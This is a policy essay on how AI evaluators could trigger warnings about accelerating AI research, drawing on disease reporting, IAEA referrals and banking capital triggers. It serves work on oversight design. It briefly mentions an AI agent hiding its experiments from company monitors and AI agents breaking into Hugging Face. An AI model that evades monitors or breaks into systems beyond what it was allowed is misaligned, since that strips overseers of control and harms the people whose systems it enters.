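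This was far quicker than in 2014. The virus had already been spreading unnoticed, but for a technical reason. Laboratories had first tested for a more common type of Ebola, which delayed confirmation by weeks (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

In WHO's declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros thanked both governments for their "frankness" and advised other countries not to close their borders or restrict trade. Uganda closed its border with Congo within two weeks. By June it was itself complaining about "unfair" restrictions on air travel by the United States and others, according to Arab News' *Uganda slams ‘unfair’ Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026). Tedros warned that travel bans could make countries less open about outbreaks, according to The Express Tribune's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*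 (2026).

Uganda kept reporting despite the travel bans, and by late August it had gone more than a month without a new case. Congo has reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). The bans have not visibly stopped either country from reporting, but an epidemic this large would be almost impossible to hide, whereas a government could more easily choose not to report three unexplained deaths.

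### When governments stop reporting

The best evidence on that choice comes from meningitis in Africa. After a 1987 outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated, reportedly focusing on travellers from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. In 1996, after another large outbreak, the WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccines to countries that could show they had an epidemic, so reporting could now also help a country get vaccines.

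Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, compared how many of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases before and after each change. Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting fell by about five percentage points a year under the Saudi rule, or between two and three countries. Once vaccines were available, it rose by about six points a year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar change.

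The decline was much smaller in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. Nobody would have believed these countries if they had suddenly reported no cases. Silence was more plausible from countries outside the belt, and many of them did not report cases.

The study's data include only reported outbreaks, so some of the decline might reflect less disease. The WHO also standardised its reporting methods when it began supplying vaccines, which probably accounts for part of the later rise. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a control, the evidence for the decline became weaker, but the evidence for the rise remained strong.

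Punishment and outside sources together can give a country reason to report an outbreak. Suppose reporting costs it 10 units of lost trade, and getting caught hiding the outbreak costs 15. Hiding costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below two thirds. If journalists and foreign laboratories raise that chance to 80%, hiding costs 12 on average and the country does better to report. Free vaccines worth 4 units would cut the net cost of reporting to 6, and hiding would then cost less only if the chance of discovery was below 40%.

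Outside sources have limits. During the Wuhan outbreak, they revealed within a day that something was wrong, but the government still controlled most of the data needed to work out what it was.

### Applying this to AI data

An AI developer is more like a country outside the meningitis belt, because it could plausibly deny that its research had sped up. Regulators could make such a denial riskier by collecting data from others. Chip suppliers and data-centre operators know roughly how much computing power a company has, though not how much of it goes to research. Employees could supply some of that missing information if the law protected them. A developer that expected news of a speed-up to reach officials anyway would have less to gain from hiding it from an evaluator.

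Early reporters also need protection, and the vaccine scheme is a good model because its reward helped contain the danger. If a developer reported an acceleration, a government could offer to help secure its models against theft. More importantly, the government could promise that any resulting limits on research would apply to every leading developer. If the first company to report a doubling had to stop while its rivals carried on, the others would learn not to report.

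That promise has to come from whoever could impose the penalty. The WHO cannot stop governments from punishing a country that reports. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) describes how an Omani health official told a government committee in February 2020 that the WHO advised against travel restrictions. Half an hour later, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China. Similarly, an evaluator that promises to present a developer's data fairly cannot guarantee that regulators or investors will react fairly.

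Those who supply data still care whether it is presented fairly. The Observer reported that Ugandan officials objected when international reports combined their Ebola figures with Congo's, because they thought this caused unnecessary alarm about Uganda. Pooling data from several AI companies protects their secrets, but a company that had its research under control might resent being grouped with one that did not.

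Intermediate alert levels could also encourage reporting, because if the only alarm is an emergency, a government or company has to fear that any report could lead to one. Before the 2024 amendments, negotiators considered an "early action alert" for outbreaks that fell short of an emergency. Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer?* notes that a review committee had earlier doubted that an intermediate level would make governments act on the WHO's advice. Governments rejected the alert and created a level above the existing emergency, called a "pandemic emergency".

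The committee's doubt was about the people who receive warnings, but a lower level might still help those who supply the data. For AI, the lowest level could be a private consultation about a quarter's unusual figures, and nobody would have to call them dangerous. The next level could be a confidential notice to several governments, and the third a public warning. A holder who thought there was a 30% chance of runaway progress could use the middle level without claiming an emergency. The risk is that officials would leave awkward cases at that level indefinitely.

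### A developer can walk away

A government that stops reporting is still bound by the Regulations. The WHO can ask it to verify what others have reported and can declare an emergency over its objections. Developers in METR's pilot, by contrast, could leave without announcing it. They could also choose a less demanding evaluator next time, while governments have no alternative to the WHO. There are so few frontier developers that losing even one could leave an evaluator unable to tell whether a speed-up was industry-wide.

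This makes developers easier to scare off than governments, although developers that need an outside evaluation to satisfy customers or regulators have a reason to stay. People would have little reason to trust a favorable evaluation if the evaluator could never publish an unfavorable one, so a developer that wants a credible evaluation has to accept some risk that the published findings will be bad.

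An evaluator could model an emergency clause in its contract on the treaty's exceptions. The clause might let the evaluator warn governments after consulting the developer, whether or not the developer consented. It might also let the evaluator correct the public record if part of the story leaked. Some developers might refuse to sign, but the evaluator would find that out before it depended on their data.

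A law requiring every large developer to admit an evaluator would make it much harder for developers to leave, but it would not guarantee useful data. WHO officials complained in January 2020 that China was technically meeting its obligations while stalling on the details they needed. A developer could likewise admit an evaluator, as the law required, and stall on the details.

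## Whether the body that is warned acts: nuclear inspectors and the Security Council

A holder can keep its source of data, warn the right officials and still see nothing happen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them, has more experience of this problem than any other arms-control body. Its warnings have sometimes led to sanctions or a deal, but the governments it warned have also waited years to act or done nothing.

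### How a finding reaches the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors who find that a country has broken its nuclear commitments must tell the agency's Director General, who must pass their report to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds "non-compliance", it must tell the country to correct the breach and must itself report the breach to all IAEA members, the United Nations General Assembly and the Security Council. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but America, Britain, China, France and Russia can each veto either measure.

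The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which sets the terms of inspections in most countries, is less rigid. Under it, the Board "may" report a country if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons, but must first give the country every reasonable chance to reassure it. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the drafters wanted the Board to be able to act without definitive proof, since inspectors were unlikely ever to find a bomb. A country therefore cannot avoid a report just by withholding information from inspectors.

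The agreement also specifies in advance when inspectors' warnings may include confidential information. The IAEA must protect the industrial secrets it learns, but it may give the Board any specific information needed for the agency to do its job, so an inspector who reports this way does not break a promise of confidentiality.

In practice, a finding goes through many steps before it reaches the Board. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015) describes how inspectors first raise a problem with the plant's operators and try to resolve it, and their department then writes to the government. The head of the department decides whether to involve the Director General, who may talk to the government privately before telling the Board. This spares countries embarrassment over innocent mistakes, but it also gives a guilty government time to prepare its answers.

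### What happened to the countries the Board reported

The Board has found six countries in non-compliance since 1991. Four of them show how differently the Security Council can respond.

| Country | Date of the Board's report | Votes for, against and abstaining | Response of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | 28, 2, 4 | Asked it to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
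| Libya | 10 March 2004 | No vote needed | Welcomed its cooperation |
| Iran | 4 February 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | 9 June 2011 | 17, 6, 11 | Took no action |
| Iran | 9 September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Held a meeting on 27 October |

The North Korean case began with a difference of 60 grams between the nuclear material the country had declared and what inspectors found. The IAEA formally counts only differences above 100 grams as discrepancies. But one inspector, Olli Heinonen, strongly suspected there was more, and North Korea had been evasive. According to Findlay, the staff debated at length before telling the Director General. In February 1993 the Board demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea responded by announcing it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to make nuclear weapons.

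The Security Council did little, but the United States began direct negotiations. A deal in 1994 froze North Korea's known plutonium production for eight years. After that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

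Libya had already given up its secret weapons programme when the Board reported it "for information purposes only". *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) notes that America ended one set of sanctions on Libya the following month, and that by January 2008 the country had a seat on the Security Council. Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, rightly concludes that a report need not lead to punishment, but few governments under suspicion will be as cooperative as Libya was.

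Syria refused inspectors access to several sites after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007. Russia and China voted against reporting Syria to the Security Council and opposed any action by the Council. The building had been destroyed almost four years before the vote, so the case is a poor guide to how the Council would treat an urgent danger.

The Board's decisions are political too. In November 2004 it learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The quantities were small and South Korea had disclosed the work itself, but Goldschmidt considers the case one of clear non-compliance. The Board called the failure to report the work a serious concern but went no further, partly because South Korea was taking part in talks about North Korea's weapons. Iran later exploited such inconsistencies in its defence.

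### Why the Board waited on Iran

On 10 November 2003, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported that Iran had hidden many of its nuclear activities. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, recounts that the American government wanted him to use the word "non-compliance", because the IAEA Statute seemed to make a report to the Security Council automatic once he did. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want the Board to find non-compliance yet. IAEA lawyers advised ElBaradei that he could choose his words, and he wrote of "breaches" instead.

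The Board waited mainly because Iran promised in return to suspend uranium enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken further, for bombs. Findlay adds that governments on the Board are generally reluctant to report a fellow member, and may not want to hand a case to an unpredictable Council where any of five countries can block action.

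The delay gained inspectors more access. Iran voluntarily applied the protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, according to an IAEA (2025) report, and held off enriching uranium for most of that time. But the bargain broke down in 2005. The Board found Iran in non-compliance that September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, almost 27 months after ElBaradei's report. Iran then stopped applying the protocol and resumed enrichment.

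The Board had given up more than two years in which the Council might have acted. ElBaradei's careful wording also allowed Iran to claim later that the inspectors had never found any non-compliance. Even so, the bargain was probably worth making. Inspectors could see more while it lasted than afterwards, and the eventual sanctions did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. Nobody can say whether earlier sanctions would have worked better.

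### The finding of June 2025 and the attack the next day

Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in a 2015 deal with six world powers. America left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to the 90% needed for weapons. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency linked to a programme that ended in the early 2000s. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

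Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. There is little evidence that the finding set off the attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations the previous November, and President Trump's 60-day deadline for negotiations had just expired. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend in public, but a dispute about old uranium traces gave Israel no new reason to think that a bomb was near.

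Inspections in Iran continued after the finding until the bombing began, when the IAEA stopped its work there (IAEA, 2025). Iran suspended cooperation by law a few weeks later. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had missed, according to the IAEA (2025).

Inspectors did lose access after a different escalation. In early September 2025, Iran agreed in Cairo to let inspections resume, but Britain, France and Germany had already started the process of restoring the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. The sanctions returned later that month, and Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement in response, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *IAEA passes resolution demanding nuclear access from Iran; Tehran rejects*.

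The Board, meanwhile, kept putting off its report. A joint statement by the four Western powers, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), lists five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 at which the Board gave Iran more time. Iran's cooperation did not improve, and in the last reporting period before the September meeting Iran did not let inspectors into any nuclear facilities. Israel and America had attacked Iran again in February.

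The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes the step as largely symbolic because China and Russia could veto any sanctions. Eight days later, those two countries vetoed an extension for the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it. Russia argued that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue in October 2025, according to *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (Anadolu, 2026).

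Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that by 19 November inspectors had still not seen any of the bombed sites. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, and they began on 12 September, three days after the Board's report. Access therefore improved slightly after the escalation, but this sequence, like the one in June 2025, proves little about the effect of escalating.

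Before the war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, potentially enough for ten bombs. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but the agency has not been able to verify this stockpile since the bombing began. Iran says monitoring cannot proceed while America threatens further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador argues that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). His argument is more convincing as an explanation of why inspections stopped than of why they have not resumed.

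### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators could adopt the IAEA's division of labour. An evaluator would report how fast a developer's research was going, how sure it was of that finding and what it had been unable to check, and officials would decide whether to restrict the research. This would help the evaluator stay credible with people who disliked the officials' decision. But ElBaradei's experience is a reason not to be too diplomatic. If a developer has crossed a threshold in its own safety framework, the evaluator should say so explicitly.

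A rule like the one that lets the Board act when inspectors cannot verify would be just as useful. A contract could allow an evaluator to tell officials that it no longer had enough data to judge how fast a developer's research was advancing. Such a notice would reveal no trade secrets, and it would make it harder for a developer to leave an assessment silently, which METR's pilot allowed.

Evaluators should also prepare to lose access once they escalate. The figure of 440.9 kg still matters because the IAEA established it before the war, and Iran now has to account for it. An evaluator could similarly give a regulator a dated record of a developer's compute use and research speed before issuing a warning. That record would go out of date much faster than a uranium inventory, since a stockpile does not grow when nobody is enriching.

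The veto is a more serious obstacle. America and China are home to the leading AI developers, and either could stop the Security Council from restricting its own companies. Goldschmidt suggested that the Council agree in advance on consequences for any country that broke the rules and then refused to cooperate. Governments might accept such a rule for AI more easily before they know whose company will break it first. A new international body could also let a majority of its members publish a finding, even if they could not enforce it. The IAEA's Board did this in June 2025, when it released its resolution and the Director General's related reports.

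AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. No treaty requires developers to admit international inspectors, and no board of governments has to decide what a finding means. If a holder warned the US, the UK and the EU, each might wait for the others to act. The IAEA's procedure has often been slow, but it at least requires governments to meet, vote and explain themselves.

### When the recipient does nothing

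A holder who hears nothing back from officials should first find out why. The officials may be acting in secret, as they were for months after AI companies reported weaknesses in widely used cryptography. They may doubt the evidence, and the holder can then offer more data or suggest an independent reviewer. They may lack the power to act, but they should then be able to name someone who has it. The hardest case is an official who believes the warning and could act on it, but prefers not to.

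If the recipient asks for more time, the holder should ask for something in return. In 2003 the Board got wider inspections and a pause in enrichment in return for waiting. It gained almost nothing by waiting in 2025 and 2026, because it kept extending the deadline without first getting a concession. The holder could ask an official who wants another month to obtain a temporary limit on the developer's automated research, or fuller access to its data. If the official can get neither, the holder has little reason to wait.

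The holder should then turn to a recipient whose interests differ from those of the first. Someone else may act when the formal recipient doesn't, as when American negotiators, rather than the Security Council, secured North Korea's 1994 nuclear freeze.

A holder can also make inaction embarrassing. Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to debate every veto by a permanent member, and it met on 1 October 2026 to discuss the one on Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, but the governments responsible have to hear the objections in public. Similarly, a holder could announce, if its contract permits, that it sent officials a warning on a certain date and received no substantive reply. Journalists and legislators could then ask what the warning said. Even this short notice might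 alarm people, so the holder should first tell the officials about it and give them a last chance to respond.

Official inaction does not by itself justify publishing the full warning. In the earlier cost-loss example, a 30% chance of runaway progress was too low for a public warning even if officials were doing nothing. A holder in that position should keep looking for officials who will act, unless new evidence raises her estimate.

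## Fixed triggers or judgement

A holder can decide when to warn as the evidence comes in, or commit beforehand to a trigger. A trigger is a condition that, once met, requires her to escalate in a specified way, such as by reporting to a regulator.

Triggers help most when somebody wants the holder to wait. A developer with alarming figures will ask for one more month, and the request will usually sound reasonable. A holder with a written rule can answer that they both agreed to it before seeing the figures. The rule also protects a researcher who raises a false alarm. She may lose her career if she acted on her own judgement, but if she followed a procedure that the developer and a regulator approved, they share responsibility for the mistake. The developer benefits too, because it knows which results will go to officials and has less reason to hide the others.

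### Why a promise to use judgement can fail

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic argument for binding rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one example, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but once the houses exist, it makes sense to protect them, and people who foresee this will build anyway. The government ends up with the houses and pays for the defences, even though it makes the best decision at each stage.

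A holder's promise to warn "if it becomes necessary" can fail to make a developer slow down. Suppose the developer would lose 3 units by slowing its research and 5 if the holder warned officials. The holder would lose 4 units by warning, mostly through reduced access, and once the acceleration was under way the warning would avert only 3 units of harm. A holder who decides at that point will stay quiet. The developer can work this out in advance, so it doesn't slow down. If a rule forced the holder to warn, the developer would slow down, because it would rather lose 3 units than 5, and the holder would never have to send the warning.

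A fixed trigger works only if the developer believes that the holder can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass economic rules that took effect only after two years, so that nobody could change them to suit the moment.

### What judgement can catch

A fixed trigger is no more reliable than its indicator, and indicators of AI progress are unreliable and go out of date. Companies can also manipulate an indicator once a trigger depends on it. If a trigger depended on the share of code that AI writes, a developer could lower the measured share by having people retype some of the AI's code.

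The worst danger may also be one that no trigger covers. A trigger based on research speed would not detect an agent hiding its experiments from the company's monitors, though any competent researcher would see that as a reason to alert someone. Staff may even mistake a figure just below the threshold for proof that nothing is wrong.

### The American banking law of 1991

The best-documented test of triggers comes from American banking. In the early 1980s, high interest rates ruined many savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which had made long mortgage loans at low fixed rates. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets were insolvent, according to the FDIC's history of the period. Closing them would have cost roughly $25 billion, far more than their insurance fund had. Their regulator let them stay open and cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% of deposits to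 4% in 1980 and 3% in 1982. Many thrifts with nothing left to lose then took big risks with insured deposits.

Politicians added to the delay. In April 1987, five senators met regulators about Lincoln Savings, a California thrift whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised money for them. Examiners in San Francisco recommended seizing Lincoln that spring, but their superiors in Washington took the case from them. The government seized Lincoln two years later, and its failure cost taxpayers about $3 billion. FDIC researchers Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut later estimated that the whole thrift crisis cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion.

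Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", a set of rules for what supervisors should do as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. The table gives two of the main capital ratios. A bank that falls short on any ratio drops into a lower band.

| Band | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of total assets | Main consequence |
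|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Supervisor must impose further measures, such as a share sale, a merger or new managers |
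| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Government takes control within 90 days, with limited exceptions |

The law allows some judgement in both directions. Supervisors can treat most banks they find unsafe as if they were one band lower. They can also postpone taking over a critically undercapitalised bank if the FDIC agrees and they document why another course would be better.

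The triggers did change behaviour. The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks raised their capital ratios after the law without taking offsetting credit risks, although bank profits were also recovering in those years. The 2008 crisis was a harder test. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as the losses from failed banks that had not gone through it.

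The GAO blamed the use of capital as the indicator, because capital falls only after a bank has recorded its losses, by which time the bank may be beyond saving. Measures of earnings, liquidity and loan quality gave earlier warning. A joint review by the regulators' inspectors general that year found that supervisors had closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly, so the law had largely ended the practice of keeping failing banks open. But the GAO also found that supervisors had not consistently used their freedom to act before the triggers were reached. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when depositors rushed to withdraw their money in 2023, although its supervisors had known of its weaknesses for years.

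For AI, this experience favours using an early indicator with a low threshold to trigger a fairly harmless action. It also gives reason to doubt that people who are free to decide when to act will do so in time.

### Thresholds in the developers' own frameworks

Frontier developers already have something like these bands. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The table shows how three of the companies define dangerous automation of AI research. It uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025), and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026).

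| Developer | Measure of automation | Measure of speed | Whom the company undertakes to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical": a superhuman research scientist | "Critical": a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The public, when it releases a frontier model |
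| Google DeepMind | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Governments, as an aim, if the risk to public safety is material and unmitigated |
| Anthropic | Can replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further | The public, within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed |

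Anthropic's measure of speed is the most precise. It compares progress with what the company would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year triples computing power and triples the efficiency of algorithms, effective computing power grows 9-fold, so a year at double speed would bring 81-fold growth. Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the danger the company has in mind is growth of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year.

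OpenAI's measure of speed would trigger much later. If "several months" means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it crossed the line. It would then have to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that OpenAI has never defined those safeguards and decides for itself whether it has crossed the line. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

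None of the three frameworks firmly requires the company to tell a government that a model has crossed a research threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises to publish findings with each frontier release, which would not cover a model kept for internal research. Anthropic's policy does cover internal models, and it requires an outside review if a model crosses the research threshold and the company redacts so much of its report that readers can't judge the conclusions. The reviewer sees a nearly unredacted version and has 30 days to comment publicly. State laws add confidential summaries of internal risk, but the developer writes them.

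*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. It proposes counting a company as having automated most of its research if giving up its AI agents would hurt its productivity more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. But it calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

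### What happened when models came close

Anthropic's original 2023 policy set a fixed trigger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In 2024 it added a threshold for AI research, which it split in two in March 2025. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

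On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this lower threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR noted in its review. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy, removing the entry-level threshold and the general promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

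Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the world might become less safe if one company paused while less careful rivals carried on. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It had already written the kind of risk analysis that crossing the old threshold would have required. Even so, the company removed the threshold shortly after finding that it could no longer be sure whether its models had crossed it.

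Anthropic also changed the remaining threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, required only that progress had doubled compared with what the company would expect without AI, and that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". On 8 July Anthropic added the comparison with its fastest earlier progress and changed "could" to "seems likely to". Both changes make the threshold harder to cross. The company explained that it wanted to catch the start of runaway improvement, not a steady pace that would merely have been slower without AI. The distinction is sensible, but the new wording took effect a week before 15 July, the date that Anthropic's next risk report covered.

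According to SiliconANGLE, that report found that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, though the company was less confident of this than before. METR concluded in November that Anthropic plausibly had crossed it. Anthropic had also delayed a set of ambitious security projects, one of the safeguards it plans to have ready by the time it reaches the threshold. It moved the deadline for their first phase from May to the end of September to free people for other safety work (Anthropic, 2026).

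Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, used a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. Version 3.0 gives no number, which leaves more room for argument about what counts as "substantially" faster. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model had reached neither research threshold.

OpenAI has loosened its rules too. It originally promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reports that under the 2025 revision, the company might release even a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

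The best test so far of an AI developer's trigger involved OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, as saying that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its new model, Astra, a day after reaching that conclusion.

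The framework then led OpenAI to encrypt the model's files, monitor all the model's internal use of tools, and pause work that did not meet the new rules, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company also stopped a large training run and restarted it on 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after first restricting work on it.

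A threshold can make a company take expensive measures quickly, as OpenAI's did. But a public break-in that nobody could explain away contributed to that response, and a gradual speed-up in research would produce no such incident. OpenAI also told the public because it thought transparency was important, not because the threshold required an announcement. By 18 August, it was already rewriting the framework.

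Mowshowitz expects companies to act sensibly when a model is obviously dangerous, but to change or work around a threshold when a model crosses it and seems harmless. He would rather they kept to thresholds even then. The thrift regulator's cuts to its capital requirement support his view. An outside holder's trigger would at least be harder for the developer to change alone.

### A sample design for a holder

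Suppose an evaluator will have continuing access to one developer's data, including its unreleased models. Before the evaluator sees any of it, the two sign a contract with the following procedure.

Each month the evaluator uses a capability index to estimate how fast the developer's models are improving, and divides that rate by the rate before October 2025. The trigger level is a ratio of 1.5. It is low because the first step is only a private report to officials, which the cost-loss rule justifies even when the danger is fairly unlikely. If the developer withholds the data, or its models become too capable for the tests to measure, that month counts as above the trigger level.

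The trigger goes off after three readings in a row above 1.5 or a single reading above 3. Suppose that in normal times one reading in ten is above 1.5 by chance. If the errors were independent, a false run of three would start in 0.1% of months. But successive readings would use many of the same models. If a false reading is followed by another 60% of the time, a false run would start in 3.6% of months (10% × 60% × 60%). Requiring three readings would still remove most false alarms, but far fewer than if the errors were independent.

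A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, gets the data after the first high reading. It has 30 days to say whether new chips, a change in the index or a single new training method could explain the result. It can't veto the report. If the two evaluators disagree, the officials receive both opinions.

The contract names two recipients with different interests and a deputy for each. The recipients might be the director of CAISI and the senior opposition member of a particular Senate committee. The evaluator must report to them within seven days of the third reading. Thirty days later it publishes a short notice: "On 31 March, a measure of AI research speed crossed a level agreed in advance. We reported this to the two officials named in our contract on 7 April." The notice does not include figures or name the company.

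The evaluator's three senior researchers can override the rule in either direction, as bank supervisors can. Any two of them can send a report early, or with no high reading at all, if they see a danger that the rule doesn't cover. All three must agree to postpone a report, and they can do so only once, for up to 30 days. They must give the officials their reasons in writing, and the public notice must mention the delay.

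If the first high reading came on 31 January, the officials would hear by 7 April, 66 days later, and the public on 7 May, 96 days later. In the earlier calculation of an intelligence explosion, the pace rose from just over twice its starting level to ten times that level in less than seven months. Waiting 96 days to tell the public would take up nearly half of that time, so the evaluator would have to hope that its low trigger level had let it detect the acceleration early.

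### How the design could fail

Whether the trigger is met would depend heavily on details that look technical when people sign the contract. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was 1.9, well above the trigger level. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4, which would not have met the trigger. A developer that understood this would argue for the second method and might have a reasonable statistical case.

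The index could also miss the model that mattered most. In August, Anthropic revealed an internal system it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) says the company did not plan to release it. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index, about a month's normal progress. But on a test of diagnosing real problems from the company's own research, it solved 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. A trigger based on the index alone would barely have reflected this large improvement in research ability. The evaluator's researchers could use their override, but bank supervisors had a similar power and often failed to use it.

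A developer might withdraw after the second high reading. The contract should therefore count a withdrawal as the third high reading and let the evaluator report even after the developer withdraws. Some developers would refuse to sign on those terms.

The public notice also has problems. If everyone knows that the evaluator works with only one developer, leaving out the name doesn't hide which developer it is. If the trigger level is public, the notice also reveals roughly how fast the developer is progressing, but if it is secret, readers can't tell how worried to be. And once people expect notices, they may take a month without one to mean that all is well, even though the trigger might be two readings old.

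The evaluator and developer would also have to revise the rule as tests went out of date, and they could borrow Kydland and Prescott's delay. A change that made the trigger more sensitive could take effect immediately, while one that made it less sensitive would wait 90 days, or longer if any recent reading was above the level. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to judge its July models by April's wording as well. If the old wording was as flawed as the company believed, the result would have been one unnecessary report with an explanation attached.
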